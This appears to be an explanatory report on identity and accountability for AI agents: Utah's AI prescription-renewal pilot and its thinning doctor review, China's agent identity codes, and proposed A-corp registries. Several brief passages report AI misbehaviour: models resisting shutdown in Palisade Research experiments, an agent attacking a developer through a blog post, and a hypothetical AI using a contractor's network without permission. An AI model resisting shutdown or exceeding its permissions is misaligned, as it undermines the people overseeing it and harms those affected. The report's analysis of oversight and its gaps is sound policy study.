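These steps provide good evidence that the patient is who she claims to be and has had the prescription before, but weaker evidence that she should still be taking the drug. Surescripts might show that a pharmacy dispensed her tablets in September, but not that her doctor stopped them after a blood test in October. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the programme treats.

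The office still decided against requiring access to patients' full health records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask for the records or offer a free video appointment, and note the reason if a patient declines both. It also proposed extra checks for riskier drugs. For example, before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding and planned operations, and the case would go to a doctor if any answer was worrying.

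The doctor who first prescribed the drug may never hear about the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their own doctors, although the company sends its data to Surescripts.

Doctronic's doctors check fewer renewals as the programme grows:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
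| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of phase two, in which the company would check 10% of cases, far fewer than the contract requires.

### The named prescriber

The contract allows the AI to authorise a renewal but also refers to a "named prescriber", a provider who works for Doctronic. Utah's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against this provider if the provider relied on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and did not deal directly with the patient or another health professional.

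The protection therefore covers a doctor who does nothing, but the ordinary rules apply again if the doctor phones the patient about a strange answer. This makes some sense, because a doctor who talks to a patient is practising medicine in the usual way, but it also gives a nervous doctor a reason not to call. The protection probably doesn't cover the reviewers in phase one, because they do more than lend their names. The contract doesn't identify the named prescribers or limit how many renewals can be issued under one doctor's name.

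The waiver covers discipline by the state, and injured patients can still sue. But the office found that Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The company also denied any doctor–patient relationship and limited each claim to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the office proposed that none of these terms should apply to renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, lists clearer liability terms among the improvements to the programme.

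The contract does not require malpractice insurance, so a patient's chance of being paid may depend on a policy that Doctronic chose for itself. The company says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems it causes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility.

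Doctronic has to log every decision point and make the log available for review. Its monthly reports to the state must include how many renewals were accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with the AI, and any complaints. It must also report any harm it learns about. The patient is in a weaker position, because the contract exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. She might have to use federal privacy law to get a copy of what the AI recorded about her.

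### Licences and numbers that presume a person

Pharmacists in the United States rely on three records to decide whether someone may prescribe.

| Record | Who issues it | What it shows | How a pharmacy can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State licence | State licensing board | The holder may practise, and in which profession | Board's website or a commercial database |
| National Provider Identifier (NPI) | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a federal agency | Which provider this is | Check digit and public register |
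| Controlled-drug registration | Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | The holder may prescribe certain controlled drugs | Check digit and DEA's registration database |

The medical licence is the requirement that most clearly assumes the prescriber is a person. A doctor needs a medical degree, exams and supervised training to get one, and the board can take it away, which can end a doctor's career but has no equivalent for software. The DEA registration depends on the licence, because federal rules allow only an "individual practitioner" with permission from a state to issue a prescription for a controlled drug. To sign one electronically, that person must use two forms of authentication, such as a password and a fingerprint.

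The NPI is more flexible. Organisations can have one, so a company like Doctronic could in principle get a number for its medical practice. But individuals and organisations receive different types of number, and Medicare's drug plans require an individual prescriber's number on each claim.

The last digit of an NPI is a check digit, which lets a computer catch most typing errors. If the first nine digits are 123456789, doubling every second digit, starting with the rightmost, and adding up all the resulting digits gives 43. Adding a constant of 24 makes 67. The check digit is the number that raises this total to the next multiple of ten, here 3, so the full NPI is 1234567893. NPIs are public, so anyone can copy a real one that passes this test, and some entries in the register are out of date.

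A Doctronic renewal can pass every check that applies to it. The named prescriber has a genuine licence and NPI, and the programme excludes controlled drugs, so nobody needs a DEA registration. These records show that the doctor was authorised to make the decision, but not whether the doctor made it. The contract partly makes up for this by requiring Doctronic to identify AI renewals to pharmacists, who can refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor.

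### Naming the software and the doctor in a health record

Health records can already distinguish software from the clinician it acts for. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has an entry type called Provenance that records how a piece of data came about. Its "who" field identifies the actor, which can be a person, an organisation or a device, and software counts as a device. Its "onBehalfOf" field identifies whoever delegated the authority to act.

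If the clinic's agent renewed the patient's blood-pressure tablets under Dr Hale's standing rule, a simplified entry might look like this:

```
target:       MedicationRequest/renewal-5512
occurred:     2026-12-04 09:16
activity:     renew prescription
agent
  type:       author
  who:        Device/renewal-agent-4.2-88301
  onBehalfOf: Practitioner/hale-48213
entity
  role:       source
  what:       MedicationRequest/original-3307
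```

The target is the new prescription, and the entity at the bottom is the older one it renews. The middle of the entry shows that the software wrote the renewal under Dr Hale's authority, but doesn't suggest that she read it. If she reviews the renewal on 7 December, the clinic should add a second Provenance entry with that date, giving her the type "verifier". An investigator could then see that the prescription went out three days before a doctor reviewed it.

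"onBehalfOf" can name only one party, so the clinic would need another agent block or a separate entry to record that the agent was also using the patient's authority. An entry can also be valid under the standard without being true. As with a signed agent ID, it could still name Dr Hale after she had left, even if the clinic added the optional digital signature.

The pharmacist probably wouldn't see any of this. Electronic prescriptions in the United States usually use a different format, NCPDP SCRIPT, which is designed to identify a prescriber by name and number. The more informative record stays with the clinic unless somebody asks for it.

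### Legal routes for AI prescribing

| Route | Prescriber on the record | Whom the licensing board can discipline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a clinician's tool | Clinician who approves the prescription | The clinician | The ordinary rule |
| State waiver | Named clinician, though the AI may authorise the renewal | Nobody, for conduct the waiver covers | Temporary programmes in Utah |
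| AI as a prescriber | The AI | Nobody, unless a new law names a responsible person | Proposed in bills |

Treating AI as a tool is the simplest option, because the doctor who signs the prescription remains responsible under rules that courts and insurers understand. But it saves less time, and a busy doctor may approve whatever the software suggests.

A waiver lets a state try a different approach for a limited period. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant one alone and must work with the agency that regulates the industry, which for Doctronic was the licensing division. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, the doctors who advise that division, was not consulted. In a letter of 20 April, the board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for the programme's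 suspension. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

Utah has granted similar waivers to other companies. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines and must refer the patient to a human if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that another company, Nolla Health, can issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI prescribes by itself for the next 500, and its prescriptions are reviewed daily after they are issued. After that, the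 reviews are weekly and cover only a sample.

Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in the same article, points out that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. Doctronic may put a licensed human's name on each renewal to help meet this requirement. The AI might also be a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for it, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

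The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would change the federal rule so that an AI system could count as a licensed practitioner. A state law would have to authorise the system to prescribe the drug, and the FDA would have to have approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the system. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse, as a 2023 version did, unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill leaves open who would be liable for an AI's mistakes. It also doesn't change the separate DEA rules, so an AI still couldn't prescribe controlled drugs on its own.

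ABC News reports that lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Under one approach outlined in Utah's slides, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then handle enforcement. This would test the software more thoroughly than a doctor's signature does. A software licence would still need to be tied to a person or company, because suspending the software protects future patients but doesn't compensate those already harmed.

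California has a narrower law, AB 489, which since January 2026 has barred companies from using titles or phrases that imply that a licensed human is providing an AI system's medical advice. A chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr Hale" would clearly violate it. Utah addresses the same risk by requiring Doctronic to tell patients that it is an AI before it discusses a renewal. But a prescription that names a doctor who has never seen the case can give the patient much the same false impression, even if the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI.

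### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

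ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Reviewers judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious. So out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72, including about two that neither doctor was ready to approve. It would have referred the other 28, including about nine that a doctor would have renewed.

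The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks. Second doctors examined only the cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the first doctor approved a bad renewal, no second doctor reviewed it. The reviewers also worked with Doctronic, and most of their information came from the AI's interview. A patient who forgot to mention a new medicine would have misled both the AI and the doctor. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the medical board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

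Some other evidence favours the programme. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after the launch, mentions no reports of serious safety incidents. The company rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office has also started an independent review, which will be stronger evidence than the company's own figures.

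The state has been cautious about relaxing the checks. After seven months the programme was still in phase one, and the state had removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. The contract was for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and allows one extension of up to a year, so the programme can renew prescriptions after October 2026 only if the state has granted that extension. All the published results come from phase one, when a doctor approved every renewal, so they can't show how patients fare when the AI acts alone.

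### Whether a doctor who checks a sample is a supervisor

A supervisor must see a decision in time to change it, and must have enough information and time to disagree. Doctronic's reviewers meet the first condition in phase one. In phase two, they may be able to phone the pharmacy before the patient collects her tablets, but will sometimes be too late. By phase three, no doctor will look at 90–95% of renewals.

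Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month in phase three, and two doctors would have questioned 3% of them, as in the early results. A random 5% sample would miss about 285 of these 300 doubtful renewals, and a 10% sample would miss about 270. Most of the doubtful renewals would probably be harmless, since the doctors only wanted more information. Rare, dangerous mistakes are more worrying. If there were five in a month, the chance of finding at least one would be about 23% with a 5% sample (1 − 0.95⁵) and 41% with a 10% sample, assuming the reviewer recognises every mistake in the sample.

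Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss an automated system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong, and inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. Lyell and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect among 120 medical students in a simulation, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. When the software failed to warn them about a prescribing error, the students missed more errors than they did without any software. Neither experiment tested prescription renewals, and errors were more common than they should be in a working system. But they show why a doctor's approval is weaker evidence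 when the doctor has already seen the AI's answer.

Sampling is still useful for finding common faults. If a software update caused the AI to mishandle 2% of renewals, a sample of 500 would contain about ten of them, and a careful reviewer should notice the pattern. At three minutes per case, reviewing the sample would take 25 hours a month, while reviewing all 10,000 renewals would take 500 hours, the work of roughly three full-time doctors. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told ABC News that he hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients, which would be hard if they reviewed every renewal.

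The best defence of light review is that ordinary renewals don't get much attention either. The office's memo describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and notes that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without contacting the prescriber. The comparison is fair for low-risk drugs, but a fault in the AI could affect everyone who uses it, while a careless doctor affects only their own patients. A pharmacist who gives an emergency refill also at least makes the decision herself.

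A doctor who samples 5% of cases is therefore an auditor of the system and should be recorded as one. Someone with the power to change the AI's rules or stop it could reasonably answer for the system as a whole. Naming that person as the prescriber of each renewal is misleading and creates the kind of scapegoat that UK bankers worry about. A sensible compromise would be to keep reviewing every renewal for blood thinners and other riskier drugs, and sample the rest.

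In phase three, the pharmacist may be the only licensed person who handles every renewal. She knows that an AI produced each one and can ask for a doctor, but she has not seen the patient's answers, and she may assume from a doctor's name on the prescription that a doctor has. Doctronic could add a field to each prescription showing whether a doctor reviewed it before it was sent.

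## China's identity codes for agents

By July 2026, China had begun giving AI agents their own identity codes. The codes come from GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part set of national technical documents that the government announced on 26 June. In November, China's internet regulator and ten other bodies issued separate rules on digital identity for people, organisations and objects. Only one article of those rules mentions agents. A third scheme, which CGTN (2026) described in May, gives each humanoid robot a 29-digit code.

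### Guidance that may become compulsory

Chinese national standards labelled GB are mandatory, those labelled GB/T are recommended, and those labelled GB/Z are guidance. A company therefore breaks no rule if it runs agents without following GB/Z 185. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cited a state broadcaster's report of an identity framework "for all AI agents". That phrase describes the government's ambition better than it describes what is now required.

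Zhu Meina, a senior standards official at the market regulator, explained at a press conference that guidance leaves room for several technical approaches and for trial and error while the industry is young, according to Yicai's *中国发布首个智能体互联国家标准体系* (2026). The government plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory later, but she gave no date. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European companies, adds that pilot organisations will test the codes first. Once the standards are mandatory, every agent operating in China might need a code, including those of foreign firms.

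Companies already have some reason to take part. Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that a May 2026 government policy on agents calls for wider use of the interconnection standards.

### One agent from registration to removal

Part 1 of GB/Z 185 sets out the overall design. Parts 2 and 3 cover identity codes and their management, Parts 4 and 5 cover how agents describe themselves and find each other, and Parts 6 and 7 cover how they work together and use tools.

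Suppose a furniture maker in Foshan has an agent that arranges deliveries, and the agent needs a quote from a freight company's agent. The official explanation, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), implies roughly these steps:

1. The furniture maker applies to an identity registration service provider.
2. Once the agent passes verification, the provider opens an account for it, allocates a code and issues credentials.
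3. The furniture maker registers and publishes a description of what the agent can do. The freight company has already done this for its own agent.
4. The delivery agent looks for an agent that quotes for freight, and a discovery service finds the freight company's.
5. The two agents authenticate each other before they exchange anything else. The freight company's system uses the credentials and the result of that check to decide what the delivery agent may do.
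6. The furniture maker later retires the agent, and the provider revokes its identity. If the agent had only been misbehaving, the provider could have suspended it and reactivated it after a repair.

The ministry describes the code as hierarchical but doesn't list its levels. The first level might identify the provider, which would let several providers allocate codes without producing duplicates. The ministry also doesn't list what an applicant must state about the organisation responsible for the agent, so "verification" could mean checking a business licence or, as on Moltbook, checking hardly anything. The freight company needs to know which of these it means before relying on the code.

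It is also unclear whether the furniture maker needs one code or many. The ministry promises that each code belongs to a single agent, but doesn't say whether two running copies of an agent count as one. If they do, the codes are less precise than the instance IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed.

The design includes users, who start tasks and receive the results. But the ministry doesn't mention a record of which employee asked for the quote or how much the agent may spend. An identity code would help fill in the owner's row of the clinic's model record, but the furniture maker would still need something like signed delegation for the user and the scope.

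Researchers had proposed similar designs before. *ACPs* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes protocols for registration, discovery, interaction and tools, and demonstrates them with agents that cooperate to book a restaurant. *MACP* (2026), an IETF internet draft, defines an "Agent Identity Code" and a management centre that issues credentials. Neither document is the Chinese standard itself, so their details can't fill the gaps in the ministry's explanation.

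### Early use and the official aims

Ma reports that a first group of 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, won approval as pilot users in December 2025. By June 2026, according to Yicai, more than 50 companies were running pilots and a prototype had passed tests of its main functions. Wang and Xia (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, describe a ceremony in Beijing where organisers issued the first codes, more than 2,000 of them, to agents in key industries.

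These figures show that companies are willing to register, at least when the government encourages them, but not that the codes have made agents safer or easier to trace. None of the three reports gives the number of suspended codes or false registrations, or describes a case in which someone used a code to find the company behind a harmful agent.

Officials give three main reasons for the standards. The first is interoperability, because agents from different Chinese companies often can't work together. Common rules for descriptions and messages should help. But guidance accommodates several technical approaches, which is Zhu's argument for it, so two companies might both follow it and still have trouble connecting their agents.

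The second claimed benefit is lower cost. This is plausible because a company that can reuse standard components has less custom software to write, but officials have published no estimate of the savings. The standards could add costs for companies that also work abroad. The ministry argues that foreign protocols such as the Model Context Protocol have not produced a consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs, so an exporter might have to support both a Chinese protocol and a foreign one.

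The third is traceability. A unique code can lead an investigator to the agent's account at the provider, but the investigator also needs logs to reconstruct what the agent did. Zhu listed agent auditing among the standards the government still has to develop.

### Digital identity for people, organisations and objects

The November rules create a national system of "distributed digital identity". Each identity consists of a unique identifier, cryptographic keys and signed credentials, and relies on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers. The regulator published a draft on 18 June and took comments for a month, according to USITO's *Call for Comments* (2026). The final rules take effect on 1 March 2027.

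The official text is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026). Article 6 names the authority that checks each kind of domestic applicant, and Article 7 covers applicants from abroad.

| Applicant | Who checks the identity |
|---|---|
| Person in mainland China | Police authorities, using the national network identity service or other channels |
| Government body or public institution | The central authority for government staffing |
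| Company or other organisation | The authority that manages organisations' registration codes |
| Industrial equipment or goods | The industry ministry, through its existing identifier system |
| Foreign company | The new identity service, using documents such as notarised proof |

This table has no row for agents because the rules don't provide a way to register them. Article 34 only encourages people to use the system for agents' identities. A factory robot might count as industrial equipment, but a software agent doesn't clearly fit any category.

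An agent could still benefit indirectly. Article 12 lets users sign their own credentials, including ones that let someone else handle business for them. The furniture maker could register as a company and perhaps sign such a credential for its delivery agent, which would be a form of signed delegation. But the article doesn't mention agents or explain how a credential would limit spending or time.

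The Cyberspace Administration of China authorises an operator to run the blockchain, and every participating institution must use the authorised service. Organisations that issue credentials must notify the regulator, take responsibility for the accuracy of what they sign and keep its status up to date. A working group of state bodies coordinates the system.

For individuals, the national network identity service, which began in July 2025, provides the link to real names. Under the Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), a person who proves her identity with official documents can get a "net number" and a "net certificate". These contain no readable personal details, so a website can confirm that she is a real person without learning her name. The number still corresponds to her legal identity, so the authorities running the service can presumably connect the two.

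GB/Z 185 and the digital identity rules are separate measures. The rules don't mention GB/Z 185, and the industry ministry's explanation doesn't require an agent's owner to have one of the new identities. A registration provider could choose to accept such an identity as proof of who owns an agent, and Article 34 would support that choice.

### Anonymity and state control

Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) warns that the digital identity rules are likely to erode what remains of online anonymity. This criticism is of those rules, not the agent codes.

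The group's claim that the state controls every stage is well supported. Users may hold their own credentials and stop using them, but the regulator chooses the operator and decides which service everyone must use. The term "distributed" refers to how the system stores its records, not to who controls it.

The rules repeatedly describe registration as voluntary, and companies that provide digital identities must keep it voluntary. The rules also encourage using these identities for taxes, transport, customs, digital currency and logging in to online platforms. No article requires a website to keep offering another way to log in, so a voluntary identity could become hard to avoid. The rules are not yet in force, so it is too early to know whether this will happen.

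Chinese Human Rights Defenders also fears that the authorities could connect a person's finances, movements and online activity. Article 38 limits this kind of tracking by companies that provide digital identities. They may not link a person's identifier to her other account data unless they have both a business need and her consent, and they may not use records of identity checks for profiling or marketing. But the group is mainly worried about the state, and the rules place no matching duty on the operator or the police beyond a general obligation on participants to protect personal information.

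Two further objections are valid. Identifiers are permanent, so a person who stops using hers may leave behind records that can still be traced to her. Also, no independent body oversees the authorities that check identities. They must keep records that others can audit, but they handle complaints about their own work.

If these identities become the usual way to register agents, the state could trace an agent's owner more easily than the agent's victims could. The rules contain no procedure for a private person to ask who is behind an identifier. If the matplotlib agent had been registered this way, the police might have found its owner within an hour, but Scott Shambaugh might still have had to appeal to the owner on his blog. Selective disclosure could hide an owner's name from a website, but not from the authority that issued the identity.

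### Keeping the codes accurate and recognised

A single national system for agent codes lets the freight company check any Chinese agent in the same way, without learning a different scheme for each supplier. Two agents shouldn't have the same code, and when a provider revokes a code, every company that checks the agent's current status can refuse the agent. GB/Z 185 allows several providers, so this works only if they share their records or each code shows which provider to ask.

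The ministry promises that no two agents will share a code, but the same agent could still be registered more than once. If a provider revoked the delivery agent's code after a fraud, the furniture maker might register the same software with another provider under a new name. Providers could prevent some of this by comparing the organisations behind applications, but a dishonest owner could apply through another company.

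The issuer also can't tell from a code whether the registered organisation still controls the agent. Suppose the furniture maker sells its delivery business and hands over the agent with its keys. The agent will still authenticate correctly, and the freight company will see the old owner's registration until somebody updates it. GB/Z 185 provides for updates, but the provider has to hear about the sale. Regular renewal would help, especially if the provider asked the registered organisation to prove that it could still change the agent's settings or shut it down, since a check that only confirmed that the company exists would miss the sale.

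A national system doesn't need to keep all its records in one place. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a test on an Alibaba Cloud platform in which a central root lists trusted registries but holds no data on individual agents. Keeping that data in separate registries spreads out the personal and commercial information that an attacker could steal. Each registry adds its own suffix to the names it issues, so two registries can both have an agent called "freight-quotes". However, the search service keeps local copies of the registries' data, so an agent that a registry has just removed may still appear in search results until the next update.

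Recognition abroad is a separate problem. A shipping company in Rotterdam would have to decide whether to trust a Chinese provider's checks, and a Dutch court might need other evidence of who owned the agent. Wang and Xia report that the organisers have published an English translation of the standards and plan to promote them in South-East Asia. SESEC expects China to propose its protocols to international standards bodies too. One of these bodies, the UN's digital technology agency ITU (2026), started a group in July to develop frameworks for trusted digital identity and accountable agents. A shared format would make Chinese codes easier to read abroad, but the shipping company would also need to know what the provider had checked and whom to contact if the code was wrong.

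## Proposed public registers of agents

China's codes give each registered agent a number, but the official explanation does not define what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats this as a central legal problem and proposes registering a new kind of company that AIs run, instead of the AIs themselves. Rival proposals would register agents, AI authors of scientific papers, or identities tied to a computer chip. These are all still proposals, but the European Union has already passed a law to create a database of high-risk AI systems.

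### Why it is hard to say what one agent is

Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets her AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends a group of small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Her smart speaker and an outside network-mapping service also take part. Three months later, the FBI visits because one of the AIs has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the AI that approved the connection.

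The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they started with the same model and instructions, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. Counting by model would also count AIs from different companies as separate agents, even though they were working closely together.

Changes over time also make an agent hard to identify. An agent might get a new model in March and new instructions in April, then lose its conversation history in May, and no single change clearly makes it a different agent. Someone can also copy the model alone, the model with its instructions, or everything including the conversation so far. If two full copies then diverge, there is no more reason to call one the original than the other. Inspecting the software doesn't help much, because nobody can reliably work out an AI's goals from the billions of numbers in its model.

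Instance-level IDs would help the FBI find the copy that approved the connection, but they wouldn't show which of the other AIs were working towards the same goal.

### Finding the human and telling the AIs apart

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and a responsible human "thin" identity. Investigators who traced the connection to the householder, or to whoever ran the network-mapping service, would have established thin identity even if they never learned how many agents were involved. "Thick" identity means sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one.

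Arbel and colleagues argue for thick identity on the grounds that owners cannot foresee or supervise everything an agent does. When a shop employee attacks someone, the law considers the employer's part but also punishes the employee, who knew about the plan and could most easily have stopped. Penalties on an AI would work the same way only if they reached the AI that misbehaved. The authors illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. But if both are content as long as either one succeeds, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as a unit.

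All this assumes that AIs respond to legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour when penalties change. They also cite experiments by Palisade Research, in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. These results make the assumption plausible, but a model that avoids a fine in a short simulation might ignore one during a month of real work.

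Others doubt that the law should try to discipline agents. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan's view that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software design already disciplines agents, arguably better than the law disciplines people, because an agent usually has to send its requests to another company's server, which can refuse them. This works well for a bank or an airline, but it would have done little to protect Scott Shambaugh, since the agent that attacked him needed only permission to publish a blog post.

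The case for thin identity is much stronger and doesn't depend on any theory of what AIs want. Most of the proposals below aim only at thin identity.

### How an A-corp would work

An A-corp, short for "algorithmic corporation", is a proposed legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its unique number, its owners and its public keys. As with land, a change of owner would take effect only once the registry recorded it.

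The owner gives a managing AI the master private key, and the manager issues narrower tokens to other AIs. In the internet example, one token might let a copy of the assistant inspect the network settings, and another might let a different copy spend up to $100. Anything an AI does with the A-corp's credentials is legally the A-corp's act, so the law doesn't require anyone to decide how many AIs the A-corp contains or whether its manager is still the same agent from one day to the next.

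Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without further help. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds both. If a manager shares the master key with an AI that has different goals, the AI may spend the A-corp's money on those goals. Careful managers will therefore give control only to AIs that share their goals. A-corps with careless managers will go broke, and those that survive should behave like coherent agents.

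The weakness is that the market removes badly run A-corps only when they fail. If a hijacked A-corp defrauds its customers and then runs out of money, the customers are still unpaid. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the human owner may also have different goals from the AI manager and can withdraw the assets as dividends.

### Checking an order against the registry

Suppose Maria Sato owns a restaurant in Ohio and has an A-corp that buys her equipment. On 12 May 2027, its purchasing agent orders a $7,400 oven from a supplier that has never dealt with it.

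| | Registry entry | Order |
|---|---|---|
| A-corp | 47291, active | 47291 |
| Owner | Maria Sato, since 1 February 2027 | Not stated |
| Key | Public half of the purchasing key | Signature made with the private half |
| Goods | Kitchen equipment | One oven |
| Limit | $10,000 | $7,400 |
| Market | United States | Delivery in Ohio |
| Date | Valid until 30 June 2027 | 12 May 2027 |

The supplier's software would check the order like this:

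1. It looks up 47291 and takes the public key from the registry, because a fraudster could have sent a false key with the order.
2. It uses that key to verify the signature.
3. It compares the goods, price, market and date with the agent's permission.
4. It confirms that neither the A-corp nor the key has been suspended.
5. It accepts the order and saves the registry's answer along with the signature.

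Arbel and colleagues estimate that checking the register would take 100 to 300 milliseconds, whereas a bank may need phone calls, notarised documents and a board resolution to confirm that someone can sign for an ordinary company. A supplier that checks the register also avoids a common legal argument about whether an employee who seemed to have authority really had it.

The check doesn't show whether the A-corp can pay, so the supplier might still ask for a deposit. It could also miss overspending, because if the $10,000 limit applies to each order, the agent could buy two ovens from different suppliers for a total of $14,800. Somebody would have to keep a running total, as with the traveller's flights.

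Publishing this much detail lets the supplier see the $10,000 limit, which AP2 would normally hide from a store. Arbel and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether to reveal the owner's name. They want A-corps to "publicly tie AI actions to known humans", but they compare the credential to a payment card, where the seller doesn't normally learn who the holder is. The registry could resolve both problems by showing the supplier only that the order is within the agent's permission, and disclosing the name and limit only to investigators.

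The rule treats every properly signed act as the A-corp's, so a stolen key would hurt Sato more than the supplier. A thief could apparently order a $9,000 refrigerator and leave her A-corp with the bill.

### Shell entities, empty accounts and owners abroad

Arbel and colleagues require owners of A-corps to identify themselves, but say little about how a registrar would check that the named person really controls the A-corp. A fraudster could set up 200 A-corps, take deposits through each and disappear. If he registered them all in his own name, a supplier could search for him and see that he owned them all, which would be an improvement on company registries that don't list owners. But he is more likely to pay strangers to act as owners.

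Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and the cost of funding each A-corp to discourage mass registration. But a fee low enough for a household assistant won't stop a profitable fraud. At $50 each, 200 A-corps would cost $10,000, which a couple of large deposits might cover. Courts can make owners pay personally ("pierce the veil") when they use a company to hide fraud or mix its money with their own. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily for A-corps, but a court would still have to find the fraudster when the registered owner is a stranger paid to stand in.

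An honest owner can cause similar losses by putting too little money into an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what she had invested. If Sato's A-corp held $6,000 and one of its delivery robots did $90,000 of damage, the victim might be left $84,000 short. A court could make Sato pay if the A-corp had been badly underfunded for the work it did, or if her own negligence had caused the accident. Arbel and colleagues argue that unlimited liability would be unfair to owners who couldn't have prevented the harm, and that limited liability would encourage people to register. They are willing to drop limited liability if experience shows that owners should pay more.

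Limited liability is acceptable for a supplier, which can demand a deposit, but much less so for a pedestrian hit by a robot. Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance to pay claims. Requiring insurance for any A-corp that can injure strangers would make sense.

An owner abroad may be out of a court's reach, but the victim could still sue the A-corp and seize whatever property it has in the country. If the A-corp's money is abroad too, the registry provides little more than a name. Arbel and colleagues would put pressure on such owners by controlling access to American markets and computing power, and in time by having countries recognise each other's registries. This should work on a business that wants repeat customers but won't deter one that needs only a single large payment, so foreign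 owners should have to keep a deposit or an insurance policy in the country.

Delaware may test a related idea. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that in June 2026 a state committee proposed a supervised trial in which AI agents could run whole businesses through "Artificial Intelligence Companies" (AICs). The draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would need the support of three-fifths of the members of each house. AllMind's *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* lists the main safeguards: a committee would approve each AIC, which would have to hold capital and log its activity, and the state could suspend or dissolve it. The trial would end after 30 months.

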